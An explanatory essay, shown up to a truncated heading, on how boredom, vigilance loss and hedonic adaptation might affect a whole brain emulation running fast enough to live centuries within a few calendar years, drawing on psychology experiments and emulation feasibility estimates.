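# Boredom, adaptation and value stability over very long subjective lifetimes

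## What it would mean to live centuries within a few years

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation's speed would depend on its computer rather than on the chemistry of neurons, so the people running it could choose how fast it ran. On a fast enough machine, it might have a hundred days' worth of thoughts, conversations and moods in one calendar day. After three calendar years at that speed, it would have lived for three centuries.

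Nobody has studied a 300-year-old person, so any account of what such a mind would be like relies on evidence from ordinary lifetimes and on argument. Psychologists have measured boredom, contentment and values in people of every age, and philosophers have long asked whether an endless life would be worth having. Both the evidence and the arguments must be applied to emulations with care, because an emulation would resemble a very old person in only some ways.

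### Copying a brain, and running it faster

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs by any means, while an emulation does so by going through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

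The difference matters more the longer the life. A diary records how its writer thought at the time, but it is not enough to tell us how the writer would have changed after two more centuries. Experience alters the connections between neurons in a brain, and an emulation would have to change in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore list the growth and pruning of connections among the minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation.

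A mind's subjective time is the amount of time it lives through, and calendar time is the time that passes outside it. The speed-up is subjective time divided by calendar time. At a speed-up of 100, a mind does a hundred hours' worth of thinking in one hour of calendar time. This has little to do with the way a dull hour seems to drag, because a dull hour still contains only an hour's worth of thinking.

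*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, uses a thought experiment to argue that a faster program really lives through more time, rather than merely finishing sooner. Suppose that an emulation is conscious and that its experiences accompany its brain processes, so that it experiences answering a question when it answers one. If the program were slowed down but the experience were not, the emulation would experience a conversation before it took place. That seems absurd, so experience must keep pace with the processing, and the same reasoning applies to a program that runs faster.

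A digital model might not live through centuries in a few years, for either of two reasons. It might have no experiences at all, which the thesis treats as unlikely but possible, or our sense of time might depend on some process that nobody can speed up. Physical limits such as the speed of light must cap the speed of thought at some point, but it would be an odd coincidence if human brains were already at that limit. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom the thesis answers at length, questions instead whether speed of thought is a good measure of how much wellbeing a life contains. His doubt matters less for boredom or changes in values, which presumably depend on how much a mind has thought, done and remembered.

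### The arithmetic

Dividing a subjective span by the speed-up gives the calendar time it takes. A delay in the outside world is multiplied by the same factor in subjective time.

| Speed-up | Calendar time for 300 subjective years | Calendar time for 122 subjective years | Calendar time for 50 subjective years | Subjective wait for a reply that takes a person one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 years | 122 years | 50 years | 1 minute |
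| 5 | 60 years | 24 years | 10 years | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 3 years | 15 months | 6 months | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | under 4 months | 45 days | 18 days | about 17 hours |

The longest documented human life is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at the age of 122 years and 164 days. One study measured the same people's personalities in youth and again fifty years later, and a few studies have followed people for seventy years or more. An emulation that lived for three hundred years would live nearly two and a half times as long as Calment and six times as long as the personality study lasted, in addition to the years the person had lived before being copied. At a speed-up of 1,000, it would live through the first fifty years in less than three weeks.

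### How far emulation has got

As of late 2026, researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the nervous systems of a roundworm and a fruit fly, but nothing close to one for a human. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not within the next few years.

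Even fly emulation is less advanced than it looks. After the Janelia research campus released a new map of the male fly's nervous system in 2026, videos circulated of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strength and delay, and several of the demonstrations worked because of extra training, not the wiring. The phrase "digital twin" doesn't always mean an emulation either. Stanford University announced a project under that name in November 2026, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Its model learns from about 14,000 hours of brain scans of roughly 100 people, and such scans cannot pick out single neurons.

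The most serious gap for a long life is learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with the help of an AI system, reports that most existing brain models keep their connections fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it cannot form new memories, so it would not accumulate experience even if it ran for 300 years.

Speed is a separate difficulty. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. It took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, so a subjective year would have taken 65 calendar years. The memo puts the ceiling for a detailed emulation on hardware like today's at about five times human speed. The model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond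 of brain time, and all of the roughly 20,000 processors have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step can last at most 20 microseconds, and computing the neurons' own dynamics takes about 11 of those. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons' dynamics alone. At 100 times, it is one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and come back.

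These are rough estimates for present chips, and other hardware could change them. A smaller, faster network might also be trained to imitate the emulation. According to the memo, this would probably work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but it is much less certain to work for how the person's memories and beliefs develop over months or years, which is the part that matters here. Speed-ups of 100 and 1,000 are therefore suppositions. Much of the psychology still applies without them, since at a speed-up of five the 300 years take sixty calendar years and the mind at the end is just as old.

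### Four questions that people run together

An emulation that lived for centuries might become bored, become unhappy, work less well, or stop wanting what it wanted at the start. Some of these changes can happen without the others, though people tend to imagine them all happening together. Philosophy's stock example, the fictional 342-year-old Elina Makropulos, is bored and unhappy and has stopped caring about anything.

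Boredom is the unpleasant feeling, at a given moment, of wanting to be engaged and failing to be. A person can have a tedious job and a good life, and someone in fresh grief can be unhappy without being bored. Contentment, in turn, is a poor guide to whether a mind has kept its aims. Imagine a composer who has herself copied in order to write more operas than one lifetime allows. Two hundred subjective years later, she has lost interest in music and happily tends a virtual garden. She is content and not bored, and her memory and judgement may be excellent, but she no longer wants to write operas. Whether that counts as a loss is a separate question. The opposite can happen in ordinary old age, when a man whose memory is failing may still love the same people and hold the same convictions as he did at forty.

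Which questions matter also depends on who is asking. Someone who wants three centuries of research from an emulation will care most about whether it keeps working and keeps its aims. The person about to be copied also has good reason to ask whether the emulation would be bored or content. If emulations turned out to have no experiences, the questions about boredom and contentment would no longer apply, but the other two would, because an outsider could still see an emulation's performance decline or its choices change.

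A finding about boredom, adaptation or value stability seldom settles a question about the other two. For example, a survey in which eighty-year-olds report being happy does not show that they want what they wanted at twenty.

### Three ways in which an emulation is not an old person

Most of the evidence comes from people who have lived eighty or ninety years, because they are the closest we have to a mind that has lived for centuries. An emulation would differ from them in at least three ways.

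In an old person, long experience always comes with an old brain and body. Unless someone built ageing into the model, an emulation of a thirty-year-old could gather 300 years of experience while its model neurons stayed as they were at thirty. It would then avoid the declines that ageing tissue causes, but also miss any benefits.

An emulation would have its own way of deteriorating, though. According to the memo, the rules by which neurons change over hours and days are poorly understood and sensitive to small chemical differences, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably drift away from the original as people do under long exposure to a drug, still recognisable but altered in mood and personality. An error too small to notice in a week's trial might matter a great deal after a century. Anyone who found such an emulation changed would have to work out whether 300 years of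 living or a fault in the model had caused it.

A woman of ninety knows roughly how much time she has left, whereas an emulation might reasonably expect either to go on forever or to stop without warning. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes both possibilities. Digital people need not age or die and can have backups, but some could be temporary copies, and whoever controls the computer could reset whole communities to an earlier state. An emulation's survival would also depend on someone continuing to pay for it. The memo estimates that running one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, so 300 subjective years at a speed-up of five would cost about $21 billion.

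The last difference is that everything outside would seem slow. At a speed-up of 100, a sentence that takes a person outside five seconds to say would last more than eight subjective minutes, and at 1,000 nearly an hour and a half. Ordinary conversation with people outside would be impossible unless the emulation slowed down for it. For daily company, it would depend on other emulations running at its own speed or on whatever its virtual surroundings provided. News would also arrive slowly. At a speed-up of 100, a government's four-year term would last 400 subjective years.

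People who live very long usually outlive many of those close to them and see the world around them change. Jeanne Calment outlived her husband, her daughter and her grandson, and when she died the world had little in common with the Arles where she was born in 1875. An emulation that lived 300 years at a speed-up of 100 would instead find its friends only three years older, most of them still in the same jobs. One of them might still be waiting for a reply to a letter that the emulation had forgotten two centuries earlier in its own time.

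## What boredom is and what causes it

In *The Unengaged Mind* (2012), the psychologist John Eastwood and his colleagues compared older theories of boredom and found that they all share the idea that a bored person wants to do something satisfying and can't. They described this state as a failure of attention: the person can't focus on what a satisfying activity requires, such as a page of a book or a train of thought, dwells on that failure, and blames the surroundings for it. A passenger on a delayed train who reads the same paragraph four times, notices, and blames the dreary station meets all three conditions.

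This momentary feeling is state boredom. Boredom proneness is a person's lasting tendency to feel it, and isn't just a stronger form of the feeling. Hunter and Eastwood (2018), in *Boredom and Attention*, found that the two relate differently to how well people keep their attention on a task. The tendency may reflect how willing or able someone is to concentrate for long, whereas the feeling may come from failing to concentrate in the moment. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, suggest that boredom-prone people may find only a narrow range of activities engaging. If so, an emulation of a boredom-prone person would presumably run out of engaging activities sooner, so it would matter whom one chose to copy.

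### What people mistake for boredom

A bored person wants something to hold their interest and can't find it, whereas an apathetic person doesn't mind having nothing to do. A man who lies on the sofa all Sunday, changing the channel every few minutes because nothing holds his interest, is bored, though he may look apathetic. He would have been apathetic if he had left the television off and not minded. Danckert and Elpidorou call it a myth that boredom makes people inert, since bored people more often describe themselves as restless and agitated.

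Fatigue is harder to separate from boredom. A translator in her ninth hour of work on a book she loves may be unable to take in another sentence, yet there is nothing else she would rather translate, and she will return to it after a night's sleep. A night watchman who has sat still since ten o'clock is well rested and wants something to happen. But the remedies overlap, and a change of work can relieve part of what looks like tiredness. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people doing a monotonous watching task rested, switched to another task or carried on without a break. Those who rested did best on the original task afterwards, those who switched to a sufficiently different task came second, and those who carried on did worst.

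Satiation is having had enough of one thing. A pianist who has played the same sonata every evening for a month may not want to hear it again, but she isn't bored if she happily turns to another. She would be bored if her contract required her to play the first one for another month.

Depression is the hardest condition to distinguish from boredom. A prisoner who has had nothing to read or do for months may be listless, low, and convinced that every day is pointless, and a visitor might well think he is depressed. Bringing him books should show the difference. If he is only bored, he will probably brighten, but if he is depressed, he may be unable to enjoy them. He could also be both.

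### Attention and meaning

The psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson proposed in 2018 that people get bored when they can't keep their attention on what they are doing, or when it serves no goal they care about at the time. Concentrating is hard when a task demands much less or much more than a person can give, which is why an incomprehensible lecture can be as boring as stuffing envelopes. Across 14 studies with 1,364 participants, difficulty in concentrating and lack of meaning each predicted boredom, largely independently. Participants also found the same dull task less boring when they were offered a donation to charity for doing it.

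Long experience would make some activities too easy to hold a person's attention and make others possible. A chess player with a century of practice might find most opponents too weak to interest her, but a proof that was too hard for her at thirty might absorb her after another sixty years of mathematics. She would run out of suitable tasks only if her skill outgrew everything there was to do. Repetition is less obviously a threat to meaning. Danckert and Elpidorou give the example of regular family meals, which can matter to people without being new. But a goal can lapse for other reasons, such as when someone achieves it or gives it up.

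It isn't clear that poor attention comes before boredom. In Hunter and Eastwood's experiment on sustained attention, as Danckert and Elpidorou report it, people's initial boredom was unrelated to their early errors. After the first block of trials, those who had made more errors were more bored, and in later blocks those who were more bored made more errors. Boredom and poor attention seem to worsen each other. Military drone operators, however, report being bored by work that they are still attending to.

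Danckert and Elpidorou propose that boredom arises when engagement falls outside the range that a person wants or expects. To be bored, a mind must have some expectation of how engaged it should be, track how engaged it is, and compare the two. On this view, novelty alone doesn't prevent boredom, because a constantly changing scene can be boring if the viewer can't make sense of it, so a virtual world with endless new scenery would not be enough to keep an emulation interested.

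### The cost of staying put

Another explanation is that boredom depends on what else a person could be doing. In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued that mental effort feels unpleasant because of its opportunity cost. A mind can do only a few things at once, so working on one task means giving up others that might be better. Applied to boredom, this implies that a task becomes more boring when the alternatives improve, even if the task stays the same.

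Danckert and Elpidorou describe a direct test. One group sat in an empty room with only their thoughts to occupy them. Another group sat in a room that contained, among other things, a half-finished Lego puzzle, which they were not allowed to touch. The second group was more bored. That fits the theory, although the puzzle may instead have led them to expect to be more engaged.

Geana and colleagues, whose experiments Agrawal and colleagues summarise, obtained a similar result without forbidden toys. They asked people to choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, and told them beforehand what task would come next. Those with a more interesting task ahead found the present one more boring, and people who were more bored tried out the options more, even though they could not reach the next task early.

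Fatigue might reflect an opportunity cost too, so the theory needs some way to tell it from boredom. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that fatigue reflects the value of stopping to work through what one already knows, for instance by replaying recent experience, while boredom reflects the value of exploring. They treat the total value of an option as the reward it is expected to bring plus the value of what one might learn by choosing it:

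total value = expected reward + value of information

Their illustration has two options. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0 and is equally likely to go up or down by 1 at every step, whether or not anyone chooses it. Its average stays at 0, so an agent that cared only about the next payment would never try it. But the longer it goes unchecked, the further its value may have moved from 0. After one step it can't be worth more than 1. After four steps there is a 31 per cent chance that it is, and after a hundred steps a 46 per cent chance, with much larger possible payments. At some point it becomes worth risking one bad turn to check, because the agent can stay with the option if it now pays more than 1 and go back otherwise.

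The value of information equals how much an answer would improve later choices multiplied by how often those choices will come up. In experiments, people explore more when a game has more turns left. A person who expected to live for centuries would have many more occasions to use what she learned, and so more reason to try things. This effect has a limit because later occasions count for less in the calculation than sooner ones. If each occasion counts 99 per cent as much as the one before it, an endless series of later occasions is worth only as much as 99 immediate ones.

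People also seem to give up reward in order to learn. In another of Geana's experiments, participants predicted numbers between 0 and 100. In one version the numbers clustered around an average that people could work out, in another they were random, and in a third the experimenters told people each number in advance. Only the first version gave them something to learn. When participants could switch between versions, they spent the most time on that one, although they would have earned more by being told the answers.

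Whether an agent always has somewhere to move on to depends partly on how fast the world changes. In a later version of the model, the value of checking an option drops to zero when the agent visits it, then climbs back towards a ceiling, and it climbs faster in a world that changes more often. The slow world outside is therefore a poor source of variety for a fast emulation, and other emulations running at its own speed are a better one.

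If a mind had tried everything and its world had stopped changing, it would gain nothing by checking alternatives, and the most rewarding activity it knew of would also be the best thing to do. If boredom is a sign that something else would be better, such a mind should not be bored and could go on doing its favourite thing indefinitely. Westgate and Wilson's model implies that it would be bored, because an activity it had completely mastered would be too easy to hold its attention. The theories make similar predictions about everyday boredom, but they differ on this case, which matters most for an unlimited life.

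### The electric shock experiment

Some of the best-known evidence about boredom comes from *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014). In 11 studies, the researchers left people alone for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. They concluded that participants typically did not enjoy it, and reported that many preferred to give themselves electric shocks.

Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) describe the shock study in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*. Fifty-five undergraduates each tried a mild shock and said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would pay to avoid or receive another. About three-quarters would have paid to avoid it. Each then spent 15 minutes alone with instructions to entertain themselves with their thoughts and a button they could press to get the shock. Twenty-five pressed it, including 71 per cent of the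 men and 26 per cent of the women. Most of them pressed it once or twice, but one person took 119 shocks and another 190.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds. In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) re-examined the original data on the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid the shock. Twenty-four never pressed the button. Of the 18 who did, 14 gave curiosity about the shock or its effects as a reason, and only four mentioned boredom. On average the students described thinking as somewhat enjoyable, and even those who would have paid to avoid the shock rated thinking only slightly below neutral. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had begun with much the same view as their critics, and had been surprised that people didn't enjoy thinking very much even with time to prepare and a choice of topics.

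Eder and colleagues then ran four experiments with 254 participants, adjusting the standard shock so that each person found it slightly painful. In the first, people could choose between weaker, familiar, stronger and random shocks, and 62 out of 70 shocked themselves. When another group tried every kind of shock beforehand, the share fell from 89 to 80 per cent, as expected if curiosity played a part. In the third, one of the buttons did nothing. Anyone who only wanted a distraction from thinking could have pressed that one, yet 88 per cent still took shocks. In the last, giving people pleasant topics to think about did not significantly change how many shocked themselves.

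The timing also suggests curiosity. In the two experiments that recorded it, people pressed the button most in the first few minutes and less as time went on. If growing boredom had driven them to press, the presses should have become more frequent. Boredom probably has some effect, because in other studies that Danckert and Elpidorou review, bored people shocked themselves more often than sad people did. But the experiment is weak evidence that people can't stand their own company, and it provides little evidence about waits longer than 15 minutes.

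### When there is nothing left to learn

Wolff (2024) notes in *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* that a new task often takes effort at first and then, with repetition, starts to feel empty. In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) built a computer program around a similar idea, which they call devaluation. Once an agent has absorbed some information, more of the same is worth less to it.

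They compare the program to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog tries to guess where the ball will go without knowing which throw the child has in mind, and it enjoys getting better at guessing. Once the dog can predict a throw, it can't get any better at guessing that one, so the child has to invent another.

In the program, one model predicts what will happen after a given action, and a second model makes the same prediction without the action as an input. The gap between their predictions shows how much there is still to learn from the action. In the devaluation step, the program updates the second model to narrow the gap and rewards the agent by the amount the gap shrinks. If it shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3. If it then shrinks to 0.4, the reward is 0.1, and once the gap has closed there is no reward. Because the agent chooses actions it expects to be rewarding, it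 moves on to something it can't yet predict. Without devaluation, an agent that sought out interesting outcomes would get stuck on the same few, because they would stay interesting.

Yu and colleagues tested this in a simulated landscape where some places pulled the agent in and others pushed it away. They ran each version 128 times, giving the agent 30,000 steps to explore in each run. The agent with devaluation ended up predicting the landscape better than one rewarded for improving its own predictions, though both explored widely. An agent that moved at random tended to get trapped. These results show that devaluation can help a program learn, but they don't explain why boredom is unpleasant, because the program doesn't need to feel anything to work.

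The landscape was small and its rules never changed, so an agent would have less and less to learn the longer it ran. Yu and colleagues briefly consider an agent whose second model already has all the information its actions could provide. It might stop acting, which would save energy, or it might develop new kinds of behaviour. Their program pursues the second possibility, but it can't enlarge the world it explores. People can enlarge theirs to some extent. A composer who has heard every opera can write another, and someone else may then build on it. Boredom that pushes a person to do this is useful, and does little harm as long as she can act on it. If she has run out of ideas, or nobody will let her leave her post, the boredom can't lead her to anything new.

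### Whether boredom builds up with age

People who repeat the same task usually report more boredom as the session goes on, but this doesn't show that boredom accumulates over a lifetime. Agrawal and colleagues point out that someone who practises a task for an hour a day will usually be better at it after two weeks, whereas someone who does the same 14 hours without stopping will almost certainly end up tired or bored and make more mistakes. If total exposure caused boredom, the breaks should make no difference.

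The effect of a one-day pause doesn't show what happens after the ten-thousandth return, however. The experiments above could not detect boredom that built up over decades. Wilson and colleagues tested undergraduates in the shock study, the average age in each of Eder's experiments was under thirty, and nobody sat alone for longer than 15 minutes. Comparing young people with old people would not show whether boredom builds up either, because they differ in more than age. Retired people, for example, are freer than schoolchildren to leave something dull. To find out whether years of living make people more easily bored, researchers would have to follow the same people for decades and allow for changes in their health, work and freedom to choose what they do.

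Even a finding that people become less bored as they age would be hard to extend to an emulation. On Agrawal and colleagues' account, people with little time left have less use for new information, so they have less reason to feel restless with what they already know. A ninety-year-old might be content with her garden for that reason, but an emulation that had lived just as long and expected another two centuries would have more to gain from seeking new information.

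## Loss of attention and motivation in monotonous work

People can do a dull job well while bored, or badly without being bored, so the effect of monotony on performance has to be measured separately from boredom. Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which people watch for rare signals. They detect fewer signals as a monotonous watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

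### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen using radar to search the Bay of Biscay for submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes the clock test he devised. A black pointer moved round a blank dial, 0.3 inches every second, and occasionally jumped 0.6 inches instead. People watched it for up to two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. There were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, according to *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev).

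Detections dropped sharply between the first half-hour and the second, then declined more slowly. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, puts the drop after 30 minutes at about 10 per cent. In later studies with other tasks, the decline typically ended within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, and performance then stayed at the lower level.

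Mackworth also tried interrupting the watch. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes fully restored performance. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, credit the interruption and say that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Because the call both interrupted the watch and urged more effort, it can't show on its own which of these improved performance. In another condition, Mackworth told people to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference.

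### Failing to see and failing to report

An inspector looking for cracked tiles may miss one because it looks like the others, or because she suspects a crack but isn't sure enough to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two failures. Cracked and intact tiles both give her impressions of varying strength, and the two ranges overlap. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges divided by their shared standard deviation. Her criterion is how strong an impression must be before she reports a crack.

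Suppose uncracked tiles give an inspector an average impression of 0 and cracked tiles an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. At the start of her shift, she reports every tile whose impression is above 1. Later she catches fewer cracks, which could have any of several causes.

| | Cracked tiles she reports | Sound tiles she reports as cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84% | 16% |
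| Stricter criterion: she reports only impressions above 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Lower sensitivity: cracked tiles now average 1.5 | 69% | 16% |
| Lapses: she isn't looking at 18% of the tiles | 69% | 13% |

She catches the same number of cracks in the last three rows, so only her false alarms can show what has changed. Lapses are especially misleading because putting 69 and 13 per cent into the usual formula gives a d′ of about 1.6, which would suggest that her sensitivity had fallen, when she sees as well as ever on the tiles she looks at.

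False alarms are also rare in most vigilance studies. If someone hardly ever raises one, a stricter criterion can't reduce the number much, so only detections fall noticeably, which looks like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues designed to avoid this. People watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals, and for one group the researchers mixed in names of animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to the two kinds of animal, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell.

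McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, also measured lapses, by varying the strength of the signals. People who are paying attention almost never miss a very obvious signal, so such misses suggest lapses. A steeper rise in reports as signals get stronger indicates higher sensitivity, and needing a stronger signal before usually reporting it indicates a stricter criterion. They found that 99 young adults had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last part of a watch than in the first.

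Loss of sensitivity has held up least well as an explanation of the vigilance decrement. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only slight evidence for lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) also attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, by other researchers, applied the method to existing data from 553 participants and found that lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task, but much of the decrement seems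 to occur in people who could still detect the signals if they were looking and were willing to report them.

Part of the growing caution may be a reasonable adjustment, because people often begin a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. An analysis of 30 studies that Klein and Feltmate cite supports this explanation. But this can't be the only cause, because Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour's rest, and they had presumably not forgotten how seldom the pointer jumped.

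### Why attention fails

According to the resource theory, watching uses up something the brain needs for the task, and only rest replenishes it. Underload theorists think the task gives people too little to do, so their minds wander. According to another group of theories, people still have the capacity to pay attention but their control over it weakens, so they keep the goal less firmly in mind and more of their attention goes to their own thoughts.

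Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested the resource theory by varying what people did during a break. In their experiment, 521 students saw a small oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and had to press a key when it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of the usual 20. After about three and a half minutes, each student spent just under two minutes resting, continuing the oval task, or doing one of three other tasks, then went back to the ovals. If the oval task had used up particular resources, rest should help most, followed by remembering letters, which required neither spatial memory nor watching for rare signals. Remembering the positions of dots and watching for a rare letter should help less, and continuing the oval task should be worst.

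| During the break | Change in sensitivity score | Change in reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering positions | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| Carrying on | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

On each measure, the order was one the theory allowed, which would happen by chance about once in 60 times. The result is hard to explain with the underload theory, since watching a countdown is barely more stimulating than a memory task. It isn't conclusive, because the tasks may also have differed in difficulty, and several differences between neighbouring rows are small. The sensitivity score can also fall when only the criterion has changed, as Klein and Feltmate point out in discussing other studies. Still, whatever was recovering did so in nearly the same order on both measures.

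The underload theory also doesn't easily explain why the decrement tends to be larger when non-signals come faster, since people then have more to look at. In the theory's favor, *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and showed little or no decrement, though they missed many signals throughout. But in an earlier experiment with three displays, the decrement began almost immediately. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) links mind-wandering to the worsening of performance over time, so it does seem to matter. That result fits weakening control as well as underload, because both would let the mind wander.

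The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is easier to explain if the watchers had lost hold of the goal and the call reminded them of it than if they had used up a mental resource, because a short message gives them no time to replenish it. But Helton and Russell's letter-watching task also took people away from the ovals and brought them back, and it helped much less than rest. Age is a further difficulty for theories of weakening control. Older people tend to do worse on tests of attention and inhibition, so one would expect their attention to decline sooner during a watch, but in *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (2022) they sustained it for longer than younger people did.

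Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single cause explains the loss of attention, and that several probably operate at once, to different degrees in different tasks. Which cause dominates would matter for an emulation. Blood flow to parts of the front of the brain falls as people detect fewer signals. If attention falls because the brain runs short of something the blood supplies, an emulation that modelled only neurons might not have that problem, though it would still have the person's habit of daydreaming.

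### Rest, rewards and changes of work

Rest is the most dependable remedy, but people have to know when it will end. Helton and Russell suggest that during a break of unknown length, people have to keep watching for the signal to resume. An emulation sped up 100 times could sleep for eight subjective hours in less than five minutes of calendar time, so whoever ran it would have little reason to keep it working without a break.

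Changing tasks helps only to the extent that the new task makes different demands, so a night guard who moves from one gate to another should expect little benefit.

Rewards can increase detections without making people more perceptive. According to See, people detect more signals when false alarms are penalised less. If the tile inspector's employer stopped penalising false alarms, she might lower her criterion from 1.5 back to 1. She would then catch 84 per cent of the cracks instead of 69, but she would also reject 16 per cent of the sound tiles instead of 7. Feedback on performance is more promising, since Mackworth found that it could reduce or even remove the decrement. Motivation alone clearly has limits, since the airmen over the Bay of Biscay were motivated and still missed submarines.

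### From hours to years

According to See, sentries commonly keep six-hour watches for weeks at a time without detecting anything important. Someone who did this for thirty years might get worse during every watch but show no decline over the thirty years. Suppose the tile inspector catches 90 of every 100 cracked tiles at eight in the morning and 80 by ten. If she catches 90 again the next morning, a night's rest has removed the loss, and this can happen every day of her career. If ten years later she catches only 82 at eight in the morning, after a good night's sleep, then a loss has built up that sleep does not remove.

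The experiments above measure the loss within a session, but practice can improve performance from one day to the next. At a symposium in 1961, a researcher described people who caught more signals and raised fewer false alarms on the second day. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that after several hundred trials, people could do some tasks automatically, and their performance then stayed steady for the whole session. A long career of the same work might therefore reduce the loss within each day.

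Monotony could plausibly do lasting harm in one way, by teaching people to expect that nothing will happen. People who train with frequent signals do better in later tests than people who train with rare ones, however often signals occur in the test. A sentry who has seen no intruders for ten years may have learned to expect none. A two-week holiday would not change that expectation, but regular drills with staged intruders might.

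Motivation is harder to track over years than detections are, and researchers mostly ask people how satisfied they are with their jobs. Organisational psychologists describe a "honeymoon-hangover" pattern, in which satisfaction rises when people move to a new job and falls back as the job becomes familiar. If a move can restore satisfaction, at least some of the earlier discontent came from the old job and not from a lasting loss of interest in work. But people are likely to leave when they are unhappiest, and their satisfaction might have recovered somewhat even if they had stayed. They also usually choose a job they expect to like better.

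The fall in job satisfaction after the honeymoon also doesn't show that discontent builds up over a career. To show that, studies would have to find that each new job raises satisfaction less than the one before, or loses its appeal sooner. Even then, the cause might be age, poorer health or fewer attractive openings. Researchers could run a cleaner test with emulations by giving the same job to two copies of the same person, one new to it and one with fifty years' experience of it. Neither copy would have aged.

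The evidence that repetitive work wears people down over decades is also weak because those who can't stand the work leave. The people still on a production line after twenty years are disproportionately those who minded it least or had nowhere else to go. Comparing their contentment with that of new recruits therefore can't establish whether the work did harm. Their satisfaction would also be a poor guide to their performance, since a tile inspector who stopped caring about the job years ago may still be very good at spotting cracks.

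## How people adapt to good and bad circumstances

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances, as when job satisfaction rises with a new job and falls as the job becomes familiar. If people adapted completely to every change, an emulation's surroundings would hardly matter to its happiness in the long run. Until the 2000s, many psychologists thought people did adapt almost completely, but studies that followed people for years then showed that they adapt to some changes and not to others.

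Hedonic adaptation is easy to confuse with sensory habituation and satiation. If a woman moves into a flat beside a railway and stops noticing the trains, her senses have habituated. If she still hears every train but no longer minds, she has adapted hedonically. Satiation usually passes after a break, but a family that has got used to a bigger kitchen gets no break because they use it every day.

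Of the other explanations for apparent adaptation, a changed use of the rating scale is the hardest to rule out. Suppose a man rates his life 8 out of 10, loses a leg, and then rates it 5. A year later he rates it 7. He may feel better, or he may have met people on the ward who lost far more and now give a 7 to a life he would once have rated 5. Researchers can't tell which from a single question about satisfaction.

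### The treadmill and the lottery winners

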